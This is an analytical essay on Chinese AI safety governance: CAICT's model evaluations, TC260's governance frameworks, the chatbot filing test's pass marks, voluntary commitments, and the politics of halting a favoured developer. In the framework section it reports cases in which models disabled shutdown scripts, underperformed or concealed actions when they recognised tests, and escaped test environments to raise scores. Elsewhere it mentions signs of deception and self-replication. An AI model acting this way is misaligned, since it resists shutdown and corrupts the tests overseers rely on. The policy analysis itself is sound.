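CAICT is the most active state tester whose work is public. It is a research institute under MIIT, and its laboratories have long charged manufacturers to test phones and telecoms equipment. It runs a safety benchmark and a set of voluntary company commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed group of companies and institutes in which it has a leading role.

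In July 2025 CAICT released an evaluation of fifteen models that write code. Nine belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family, four to Zhipu's GLM family and two to DeepSeek. All were open models that anyone could download. According to AI Safety in China, the testers looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. One measure, which Zhang and colleagues quote, was how often people without professional skills could obtain complete attack code.

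CAICT then rated one model "controllable", three low risk, nine medium and two high, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding reports in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A longer CAICT report in November 2025 went over the results again, and the institute warned that coding models could enable large cyberattacks without human operators.

CAICT named the three companies, but Ding notes that it anonymised most of the results in its November report. For example, it did not name the developer of "a domestic reasoning large model" whose rate of harmful output rose by 200 percent when testers tried to provoke it. Anonymity protects a company's reputation and probably makes other companies more willing to take part. It also prevents customers from avoiding a risky model and journalists from questioning its developer, so any pressure has to come from officials who know the names.

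Chinese testers sometimes name a favoured developer in their findings. CAICT and Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, jointly tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 percent of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. Researchers at Peking University found that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason without stopping. These findings may have embarrassed DeepSeek, but neither gave officials a reason to withdraw the model.

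Neither newsletter mentions any order or public response from a regulator to the two high-risk ratings. CAICT then invited companies to register models for another round of tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to register.

The lack of a public response is weak evidence that regulators ignored a real danger. "High risk" was a category on CAICT's own scale, and the danger it described may have been far too small to justify a halt. Officials may also have spoken to the developers privately. But the episode shows that a state institute can give a leading company's model its worst rating without triggering any visible procedure, because no rule attaches a consequence to the rating.

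CAICT also tested these models too late to halt them. Their weights were already public, so CAICT could test them without anyone's permission, but nobody could recall them. To test a model early enough to stop it, CAICT would need the developer's cooperation. Few developers share much voluntarily. A Concordia AI survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations.

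### China's counterparts to AI safety institutes

Several Chinese organisations resemble the British and American government institutes that tested Kimi K3. The China AI Safety and Development Association launched around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and its founders presented it as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The Carnegie Endowment considers the association's claim to strong government support credible. But it is closer to a research network, as its Chinese name describes it, than to an agency, and its members, which are existing institutes and universities, do the research. In July 2025 it convened a meeting at which companies updated their safety commitments, and 22 had signed by the time of CAICT's 2026 report. The commitments are voluntary, and the association cannot punish companies that break them.

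Beijing-AISI is a smaller institute under Zeng Yi, a scientist who has warned for years about the long-term risks of AI. Zeng co-led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an organisation that grew out of a conference the CAC runs. Where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the option of shutting the system down. CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax all contributed, but the report carries a notice that it does not represent the position of any institution or country, so the companies have not committed themselves to accepting a halt.

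Shanghai AI Laboratory does the most relevant testing of the three. It assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models, including ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba, for frontier risks. According to Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, it found that models had begun to pose some risk of helping with biological, chemical and other weapons, and showed early signs of deception and self-replication. The laboratory and Concordia AI have also proposed red lines that could trigger restrictions on a model's development or release, but the laboratory has no authority to impose those restrictions on another developer. It also builds large models itself, so DeepSeek could dismiss an unfavourable result as the work of a competitor.

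The British and American institutes cannot order a halt either, but they belong to government departments, and their staff report to officials who can take a finding to a minister. CAICT is closer to that position than the association, Beijing-AISI or Shanghai AI Laboratory are, although its work covers many subjects besides AI safety.

### How a finding would reach someone who can act

Suppose Alibaba submits an unreleased Qwen model to CAICT, and the testers find that it can break into the control systems of a power grid. They report this to the head of the institute, who decides whether to tell MIIT. MIIT officials might ask for a second test, which would be reasonable for a surprising result but would delay a decision. If they accept the finding, they can press Alibaba to hold the model back. To block its registration as a public service, they have to persuade the CAC, which has the same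 rank as MIIT and can refuse.

If the two disagree, the case goes up to the State Council or a party commission. By then the NDRC would probably want a say, as would Zhejiang province, where Alibaba has its headquarters. Any of these bodies can object, and none has a deadline for deciding. If Alibaba plans to publish the weights within two weeks and the ministries are still arguing at that point, the release goes ahead just as if they had allowed it.

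A finding from CNCERT or one of the CAC's technical centres would go through fewer steps, because the CAC could act on it without asking another ministry first. Personal contacts can also shorten the process. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* identifies a CAICT safety report's four authors as staff of CAICT, the AI Industry Alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. CAICT's researchers therefore already know officials in two ministries that can give orders.

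An evaluator could also get around the hierarchy through internal reference (*neican*), the confidential reports that Chinese ministries and research institutes write for senior leaders. If a leader writes an instruction in the margin, every ministry below has to respond, and a dispute that might have lasted months can end in a day. A frightening and easily understood result, such as an attack on a power grid, has a fair chance of prompting such an instruction, much more than a subtle result, such as a model that behaves better when a situation looks like a test.

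All of this assumes that a state tester has seen the model, but the developer's own staff will usually find a dangerous capability first. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, has said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", Zhang said in an interview quoted by ChinAI. A halt would therefore probably start with an engineer reporting their employer's best model.

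### Companies that help write the tests

Chinese developers take part in much of this work. TC260's second framework (2025) acknowledges contributions from Alibaba and Huawei, and companies helped to draft the third. CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for supporting its governance report. In the report, CAICT complains that China has no authoritative, unified system of safety tests, and says this is partly because no leading companies have taken charge of building one. Employees of DeepSeek and Alibaba also co-wrote an article in the journal *Science* about how China regulates AI.

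The obvious danger is that a company will help set a threshold that its own next model is sure to pass. This is harder to detect than pressure on a tester, because testers can run every later test honestly. The state also has a conflict of interest. Zhang and colleagues cite a legal scholar who describes the Chinese government as at once a policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator of AI. A strict threshold could lower the value of the state's investments and disrupt its own offices.

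The reply is that nobody can write good tests without the developers, who know how their models work, where the weaknesses are and which results would be easy to fake. Few officials could learn this alone. Shared membership also gives testers access to models. Ding reviewed three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that only CAICT's received regular updates, which he attributes partly to the alliance's success in getting companies to participate. Sheehan and Singer say that standards officials develop with engineers can change much faster than regulations.

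I find this reply convincing for designing tests, but much less so for deciding what to do when a model fails. Alibaba's engineers can help design tests of hacking ability without having any say in whether a Qwen model that scores too high may launch. China could separate the two roles by letting companies advise TC260 and requiring the CAC to act on the score, but no current rule does so.

Competition between developers offers some protection in the meantime. Alibaba's staff have no commercial reason to test DeepSeek's models leniently, and Ant Group helped test R1, which shows that one company will help expose flaws in another's model. But every developer on a committee benefits from a threshold that is lenient for all of them, so rivalry is more likely to produce honest tests of individual models than to produce a strict standard.

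## What China's safety tests and frameworks measure

China's safety assessment for public chatbots has numerical pass marks, but it mostly checks whether a chatbot produces text the government does not want people to read. Other official documents describe models that resist shutdown or help terrorists obtain weapons, but these documents are only advisory. An evaluator could force a halt much more easily if those dangers also had a fixed pass mark.

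### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. English-speaking AI researchers usually use "safety" for harm from a system's own behaviour or mistakes, and "security" for protection against attackers. Translators have to pick one, and they don't always agree. The standard behind the filing test is called *Basic Safety Requirements* in CSET's translation, but Zhang and colleagues call it "Basic Security Requirements". In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding avoids the choice by writing "safety/security". *Anquan* appears twice on the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), once for the safety of AI and once for the "cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

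*Anquan* also appears in the Chinese terms for national security, food safety and workplace safety. An official who promises to strengthen AI *anquan* could be talking about hackers, leaked personal data, banned political speech or a model that escapes human control. In the preface to its 2026 governance report, CAICT uses the word for AI, networks and data, and adds that AI is harder to test than the other two.

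The difference between content security and frontier risk matters most for a halt. Content security concerns text and images that could cause political or social trouble once the public sees them. Testers can judge it by asking a chatbot questions and reading the answers, and a developer can often correct a failure with a filter. Frontier risk concerns what a model can do. To learn whether a model can break into a company's network, testers have to give it hacking tools and a practice network, then work hard to get its best performance. A filter may hide this ability from ordinary users without removing it. If the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, as TC260 acknowledges, and the developer can't repair every copy.

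Some dangers, such as instructions for making a pathogen, are both harmful content and a frontier risk. But a test designed for content might only check whether the model refuses a plain request for the instructions. A biologist trying to measure the danger would split the request into harmless-looking steps, or remove the model's safeguards first.

The broad meaning of *anquan* may help an evaluator a little, because Chinese officials already take *anquan* seriously and don't need to be persuaded that the new field of AI safety deserves their attention. But this breadth also lets a developer whose model has passed a long test of political content say truthfully that the model has passed China's AI safety assessment.

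### The filing test, step by step

The assessment follows GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended national standard published in April 2025. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, which Zhang and colleagues summarise as content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. The content group includes calls to overthrow the government, separatism, terrorism and pornography, and the commercial group includes copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets.

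The national standard developed from TC260-003, a TC260 technical document from February 2024. The numbers below come from that document. The national standard also sets numerical thresholds, but details may differ. A developer can run the tests itself or hire someone else to run them.

1. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data and must find at least 96 percent of them acceptable. Software then checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98 percent.
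2. The developer writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. Each of the 17 risks in the content and discrimination groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20.
3. The developer draws at least 1,000 questions from this bank at random and puts them to the model. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
4. The developer writes two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. It tests at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and at most 5 percent of those it should answer.

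The bank of questions that a model should answer includes some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't pass by making its model avoid every sensitive subject.

Suppose Alibaba tests a new Qwen chatbot with the smallest samples allowed and gets these results:

| Test | Result | Rate | Pass mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 general test questions | 64 unacceptable answers | 93.6% acceptable | At least 90% | Pass |
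| 300 questions it should refuse | 9 answered | 97% refused | At least 95% | Pass |
| 300 questions it should answer | 18 refused | 6% refused | At most 5% | Fail |

The chatbot fails because it is too cautious. Alibaba would have to make it answer at least three more of the 18 harmless questions, without answering too many of the harmful ones, and then retest it. A failure like this could delay a launch by days or weeks, but nobody would treat it as a reason to stop developing the model.

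Adding dangerous capabilities to the standard as another category would be the easiest reform, but it would achieve very little, because a model could fail every question in that category and still pass. If TC260 gave "help with making pathogens" 50 of the 2,000 questions in the general bank, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that answered all 25 with accurate instructions, and made no other mistakes, would score 97.5 percent and pass comfortably. It would probably pass the refusal test too. If 20 of the 500 questions in the refusal bank were about pathogens, a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and a model that answered all 12 but refused the rest would still refuse 96 percent.

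An average score works tolerably well for content tests, where one bad answer in a thousand does limited damage, but a single working recipe for a pathogen could be enough for a disaster. A useful frontier test would need a separate pass mark for each danger and testers who know how to get past a model's refusals.

Zhang and colleagues seem a little optimistic in reading the standard's numerical thresholds as a sign that Chinese regulators are willing to impose standards based on capabilities. The CAC has staff who are used to passing and failing models against numerical thresholds, which many governments lack. But officials have decades of experience in deciding which political statements are unacceptable, and nobody has comparable experience in deciding how good at hacking a model can be before it is too dangerous to release.

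Even tests for more ordinary security problems have gaps. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, told the state broadcaster CCTV in September 2026 that China still needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails.

### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has published its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during the CAC's cybersecurity week. The framework lists risks and countermeasures for each, so it is the best official record of which dangers Chinese experts take seriously.

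TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, after social discrimination and changes to traditional attitudes. It describes this risk as AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and trying to seize control from humans. The technical measures in the matching section do little to address it. They deal with discrimination and with emergency controls for AI in government, infrastructure and other key sectors. Version 1.0 does not call for circuit breakers or discuss agents. It does advise developers to make sure commercial products can be returned to an earlier version, and tells users in key sectors to be ready to switch back to human methods after an accident.

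Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 15 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for the stages of an AI system's life. TC260 made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in an article on the CAC's website, according to China Daily. Version 2.0 also recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer report that an appendix called for human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision.

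The second version was also more frank about weapons. TC260 warned that extremists could use AI to retrieve knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and suggested keeping such sensitive material out of the training data. Sheehan and Singer found the countermeasures for open-weight models unsatisfying. TC260 recognised that criminals could retrain these models for their own purposes, but mainly proposed assessing more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another.

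Other state bodies were less worried. AI Safety in China reported in late 2025 that a major state-affiliated think tank, evidently CAICT, had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. If the industry ministry shares that view, a CAICT tester who found signs of loss of control would have to convince superiors who did not consider the problem urgent.

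TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, when loss of control had become much less hypothetical. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that its speed and direction may exceed what humans can foresee and control. A boxed section describes reported cases in which models altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working. In other reported cases, models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of their test environments into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust.

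That last admission weakens even a strict threshold. If a model can recognise a test and hide an ability, a good result is poor evidence that the ability is absent. A bad result is still convincing, since a model has no obvious reason to appear more dangerous than it is. Testers could therefore treat a score above the threshold as grounds for a halt, but they should be slow to treat a score below it as permission to release.

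Agents get far more attention in 3.0 than before. TC260 divides their risks into misuse of identities and permissions, errors in reasoning and planning, faults in using tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. It also warns that an agent given a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack a computer system to complete it. A separate appendix sets out a framework for managing these risks. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), attributes the new focus to models now carrying out tasks with real-world effects, not just answering questions.

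### Innovation as the first task

In the opening principles of version 3.0, TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first task" (第一要务) of AI governance. A page later, it says AI must always remain under human control. Version 1.0 already included the instruction to "prioritize the innovative development of AI". The warnings have grown since then, while the priority given to innovation has stayed the same.

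The two demands are compatible if human control is a minimum requirement that innovation must always meet. TC260 suggests this reading by telling officials to tolerate mistakes in new technology but to hold a "bottom line" (底线) and act promptly against certain risks. In 2024 these were risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By 2026 TC260 had added risks to human survival and development.

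It is hard to decide when a model has reached the bottom line. An evaluator who found that a DeepSeek model had disabled its own shutdown script could cite the principle of human control. DeepSeek could reply that this happened in a sandbox, which TC260 recommends so that companies can make mistakes safely, and that stopping the work would neglect the first task. Both would be quoting the framework accurately, so somebody more senior would have to choose between them.

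### Grades without a duty to stop

None of the three versions is binding, so none can oblige a developer to stop. Wen describes 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise companies. In the longer Chinese interview, reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compares it to a ruler for measuring a company's conduct. An official who wanted to halt a developer under a vague legal clause, such as the ban on dangerous research, could therefore cite 3.0 as evidence that the state already considers resistance to shutdown a danger.

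Version 1.0 recommends that the state register AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities reach "a certain threshold", but gives no number. A system that reached it would need safety protections from design to maintenance, but its developer could keep working on it.

Version 2.0 of TC260's framework added five levels of risk, which SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Version 3.0 keeps these factors and recommends matching the response to the level.

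Such a grading system suits AI products better than experimental models. A chatbot that hospitals use across the country would score highly on use and scale even if it were not very intelligent. A new model on DeepSeek's own servers has few users and perhaps no settled purpose, so only its intelligence would clearly count towards a high grade. Yet an evaluator would most want to stop this kind of model if it had started copying itself.

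Circuit breakers are technical devices that cut off an AI system when something goes wrong, and the company that builds or runs the system normally controls them. They make a halt quicker once someone has ordered it, but they don't give a regulator the authority to order one. They may also fail when they are needed most, since the models described in 3.0 interfered with their own shutdown scripts.

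Grading could still acquire legal consequences. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI applications. Its priorities for 2026, published on 4 April, include that grading, the safety of agents and safety guardrails, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter also describes an expert group that first met on 31 March under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a police research institute and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks. If the group agreed on a grade at which a model should not launch, the CAC could apply it through the filing process. But the proposed standard covers applications, so it could easily miss a model that has not yet been built into one.

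### Red lines and voluntary promises

The most precise Chinese thresholds come from outside the government. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework with yellow lines and red lines. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protections and oversight before continuing. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on further development or public release.

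The two organisations set red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. One biological red line is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful agents. According to Zhang and colleagues, the biology tests that the framework prescribes include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. WMDP-Bio uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and LAB-Bench tests practical research skills such as working with laboratory protocols and DNA sequences. High scores on both would be worrying, but they would not prove that a novice could make a pathogen with the model's help. DeepSeek could fairly demand stronger evidence before it gave up a model, and collecting that evidence would take time.

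Models have since crossed at least one threshold of this general kind. Concordia AI launched a new version of its risk monitoring platform on 19 July 2026, and in August its *AI Safety in China* announced that Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May it had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia AI can publish such results and send them to officials it knows, but as a social enterprise it can't order anyone to respond.

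In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them throughout their lives, including by red-teaming, and fix vulnerabilities promptly. The July 2025 version added a promise to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

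None of the quoted promises commits a company to hold back a model that does badly in testing. A developer could test a model, find that it helps with cyberattacks, add a filter and publish the weights the next day, and still argue that it had kept its word. The promise to test is still useful to a state evaluator, because officials can reasonably ask a company that signed it to show them the results.

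Only three of the thirteen developers in Concordia AI's survey had published any safety test results. The others may still run tests, since companies can keep their results private, as DeepSeek reportedly did with its tests of self-replication and hacking. A state evaluator would therefore usually have to get a developer's results from the developer.

### Rules for agents and emergencies

Two recent government documents might seem to offer firmer grounds for halting a developer. In May 2026 the government issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*, a set of guidelines on AI agents. According to the blog post *chinas first policy framework for ai* (2026), agents in finance, healthcare, government and the courts face stricter requirements for filing, testing and certification. The guidelines also promote domestic chips,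 operating systems and open-source frameworks, and come with a plan for using agents in 33 settings, from factories to city management.

The stricter treatment depends on where an agent is used. A simple agent that schedules hospital appointments could face more checks than a highly capable one that writes software, although the software agent would be far more useful to a hacker. If an agent failed certification for hospitals, its developer would lose those customers but could still sell the underlying model to everyone else.

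TC260's emergency guide of September 2025 deals with incidents. It advises providers of generative AI to monitor user inputs and model outputs automatically and in real time. A provider that did this might quickly notice someone using its chatbot to plan an attack. But the provider can't monitor a copy of the model that someone has downloaded, and a worrying test score doesn't count as an incident unless the model caused damage during the test.

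### Making developers write their own thresholds

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which each developer sets its own thresholds and commits in advance to a response. Leading Western companies already have voluntary policies like this. Zhang and colleagues also want the required tests to cover catastrophes, which they define as events likely to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

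California and the European Union offer precedents for such a rule. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models might surpass the highest tier. The estimate gives the authorities time to prepare, which might especially appeal to Chinese regulators because their decisions can involve several ministries and a province.

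A company safety policy would help a Chinese evaluator mainly because the argument about what counts as dangerous would take place before anyone has a result. Without a policy, a tester who reports an alarming score has to explain why it is too high to officials who may know little about AI and who can see which company will suffer. If DeepSeek had such a policy, the tester could show that the company itself chose the threshold and promised a particular response. A mid-level official takes a smaller risk by enforcing a company's own promise than by inventing a new standard for a national champion.

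A company that writes its own safety threshold can set it too high to be triggered, or choose a mild response to crossing it. It might promise stronger filters or better protection of its model weights where an outsider would want it to stop training. A rule that makes companies keep their promises doesn't strengthen weak ones, so a regulator would also need the power to reject a policy. In California, journalists and rival researchers can read and criticise a weak policy, but in China that job would fall almost entirely to the regulator.

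The proposal also needs a penalty for developers that break their policies. The policies would apply in the prevention and monitoring phases of China's emergency system, before officials have the power to suspend a business. Unless lawmakers extended that power or created a new one, the authorities would have no clear right to stop a developer that crossed its own red line and carried on.

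## Self-reliance, favour and what party leaders say about safety

Even with a strict threshold and a clear legal power, a halt would need officials who are willing to stop a company the leadership wants to succeed. Their willingness depends on how much the leaders value the company and how seriously they take the danger. Outsiders can't observe either directly, but they can see how the state treats DeepSeek and Alibaba and read what Xi Jinping and lower-ranking officials have said about AI.

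### How to recognise a favoured developer

The state doesn't publish a list of developers it would protect, so outsiders have to look for signs of favour. The most useful signs are meetings with top leaders, state investment, help with computing power and chips, government purchases, and a role in national plans. A leader gives up very little by meeting a developer, so a meeting is weaker evidence than a contract. But officials across China watch who gets invited and adjust their behaviour accordingly.

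DeepSeek shows most of the signs of official favour. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day the company released R1. Four weeks later he attended Xi's meeting with leading entrepreneurs. The Carnegie Endowment counts invitations like these as evidence of the leadership's new confidence in Chinese AI. It adds that Beijing encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster in critical infrastructure, and many chose DeepSeek. State investment is the weakest sign, because a hedge fund financed the company's breakthrough.

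Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, attended the same meeting with Xi, just over four years after the state began its crackdown on Alibaba and its affiliate Ant Group. A week later Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. Alibaba had a place in national plans before DeepSeek existed. In 2017 the science ministry picked it to build a national platform for "city brains", AI systems that manage traffic and other urban services. Alibaba also designs AI chips, so it serves the goal of self-reliance in hardware as well as in models.

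DeepSeek and Alibaba would be hard to halt for different reasons. Stopping DeepSeek would embarrass the leaders who celebrated it, but the company is small and has few other businesses that a halt could damage. Alibaba would still have its shopping and cloud businesses if it lost a Qwen model, but the many companies that build products on Qwen would complain. Officials also know that Alibaba survived several bad years and returned to favour, which should make a halt of a few months look less frightening.

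Favour also seems to go to whichever companies are winning. In September 2026 Zhou Li, writing for a Beijing reading society, described a "collective breakthrough" by three leading Chinese AI companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, but did not include Alibaba. Zhou cited a score of 84.5 for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, which put it first in the world, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. A safety evaluator would read that score as a warning about cyberattacks, but would find it very awkward to recommend stopping the model over a result if commentators were already celebrating it as a national victory.

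### The control that comes with favour

The state also closely controls the companies it favours. The clearest example is the restrictions on DeepSeek's staff, some of whom gave up their passports, according to press reports that no Chinese official has confirmed. The restrictions were apparently meant to protect secrets, but they would also make it harder for an engineer to take a safety concern abroad.

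The state has some control through ownership. According to the Carnegie Endowment, state entities acquired board seats at some leading companies during the technology crackdown. In January 2023 the press reported that a fund set up by the CAC had taken 1 percent of an Alibaba digital media subsidiary. Such a stake, often called a golden share, usually gives the state a director and a say over content, and it could give officials early notice of a launch. But that subsidiary didn't develop Qwen, and a director whose job is to watch for political content is unlikely to ask whether a model can copy itself.

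State control has probably hurt developers most by limiting their access to chips. American export controls restrict what Nvidia can sell to China, but Beijing has also discouraged purchases. Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, mentions China's refusal to buy Nvidia's H20 chips even after the Trump administration had made them available. Press reports in 2025 said that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, which led to technical failures and a delay, and that the CAC had told Alibaba and other companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip.

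If those reports are right, the leadership has shown that it will slow a favoured developer for the sake of a larger goal, and that it can do so without a published order. This is some of the best evidence that a halt is politically possible. However, the goal in that case was self-reliance, and officials who made DeepSeek use worse chips could believe that doing so would make China stronger in the long run. Leaders would see no such benefit in a halt on safety grounds unless they believed the danger was real.

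### What self-reliance asks for

Self-reliance means freeing Chinese technology from dependence on foreign chips, software and models. The 2017 national AI plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The main programme today is AI Plus, which the State Council launched in August 2025 to spread AI throughout society. Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese official texts, lists its six fields as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The State Council wants new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

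These targets measure use. China could reach 70 percent adoption with the models it has now, so stopping one unreleased model at DeepSeek would barely affect the figure. Taking a popular service offline would be much more disruptive. According to a report on the finance site JRJ, State Security Minister Chen Yixin put the number of Chinese users of AI products at over 500 million in June 2026, and the country's daily consumption at more than 140 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The national targets therefore leave more room for a halt before release than for one afterwards, and a halt before release would also prevent more harm.

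Under the five-year plan for 2026–2030, China is to "deepen and expand" AI Plus. Yang Jianlei, writing in the party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts* in June 2026, quotes the plan and calls for a path that is both efficient and under China's own control. Yang counts a plentiful and stable electricity supply, a complete industrial base and large amounts of data among China's strengths. Yang also admits, with unusual frankness for a party journal, that China still depends on others for high-end training chips, that foreign technology companies dominate the main deep-learning frameworks, and that Chinese researchers have been better at improving other people's ideas than at finding new ones.

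Beijing has missed self-reliance targets before, falling well short of the Made in China 2025 programme's goal of 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2025. Continued dependence on foreign chips could make a halt harder or easier. With few good chips, China can't easily replace a leading developer's work, which makes each leading model more valuable. But a halt also frees scarce chips for other companies, and in a field this crowded, a planner could present halting one training run as a reallocation of chips.

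### Ranking the statements on safety

Chinese officials say a great deal about AI safety, but their statements vary in authority. A decision of the party's Central Committee binds every party body. A speech by Xi is nearly as binding, since ministries must study it and show how they are carrying it out. A minister's essay is a good guide to that minister's department. Officials can use an article in a party journal to test or spread an idea without committing anyone to it, and a newspaper commentary has even less authority.

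The highest-ranking text on the subject is the July 2024 decision by the Central Committee's Third Plenum to "establish an AI safety supervision system". The *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* quotes the phrase next to another about improving how generative AI is developed and managed. The table compares that decision with four later statements, the last from *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal.

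| Date | Who and where | Standing | Danger named | Action requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Central Committee, Third Plenum | Binding on the party | None in particular | A supervision system for AI safety |
| April 2025 | Xi, Politburo study session | Guidance for every ministry | "Unprecedented" risks | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response |
| July 2026 | Xi, Shanghai AI conference | The same, but with a foreign audience | Risks from AI itself and from its effects | Human control at all times |
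| September 2026 | Chen Yixin, the CAC's magazine | One minister's priorities | Six risks, political security first | A monitoring platform, security reviews, new laws |
| November 2026 | Qing Yuan, *Qiushi* | Party journal, author's post unknown | A threat to human survival | Red lines, monitoring, cooperation abroad |

Authors with less authority describe more specific dangers. The Central Committee mentions no particular danger, and the only author to mention human survival is the one with the least clear standing. None of the five proposes giving a testing body the power to stop a developer.

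In April 2025 the Politburo, made up of the party's top 20 or so leaders, held one of its regular study sessions. *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, a commentary by 张 in the Global Times, quotes Xi's remark at the session that AI brings unprecedented opportunities for development as well as unprecedented risks and challenges. Xi has long made both points, and he nearly always puts opportunity first. At the same session he called for self-reliance and a focus on applications.

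Xi went further in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. A People's Daily article quotes three questions from his speech: how humans should get along with machines that begin to think, how to keep people safe when algorithms take part in decisions, and how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, also quotes him as saying that AI should "always remain under human control". That quotation would be well suited to an evaluator's report about a model that had escaped its test environment. But Xi didn't say who should check whether humans are still in control, or what should happen to a company whose model had escaped human control.

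### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence and counter-intelligence agency. On 13 September 2026 Chen published an essay on AI in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), a magazine of the CAC. The essay deserves close reading because Chen's staff could enter DeepSeek's offices at short notice.

Chen lists six risks. Hostile forces use AI to spread rumours and stir up conflict, which threatens political security. New models make cyberattacks cheaper, and Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not claim anyone had used either against China. Foreign spies collect data with AI, and careless Chinese users hand over more. Some countries restrict exports and so hold back everyone else's technology. AI unsettles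 society through biased algorithms and unclear responsibility. Finally, AI changes warfare.

Human extinction isn't on the list. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) says Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart. A Qwen model that helped a novice make a pathogen would not fit neatly under any of Chen's six headings, though it would surely alarm the ministry. A model that could break into power stations would fit the second heading well. But Chen illustrates that risk with American models, and doesn't mention that the same attackers could use a Chinese model with the same skills if it were published for anyone to download.

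The risk of foreign export controls is more troubling for an evaluator. Chen treats technological dependence as itself a security problem, so halting a leading Chinese developer would reduce one of the minister's risks and increase another. In Cowhig's translation, Chen also tells readers to treat innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline requirement. TC260's framework leaves the same conflict unresolved.

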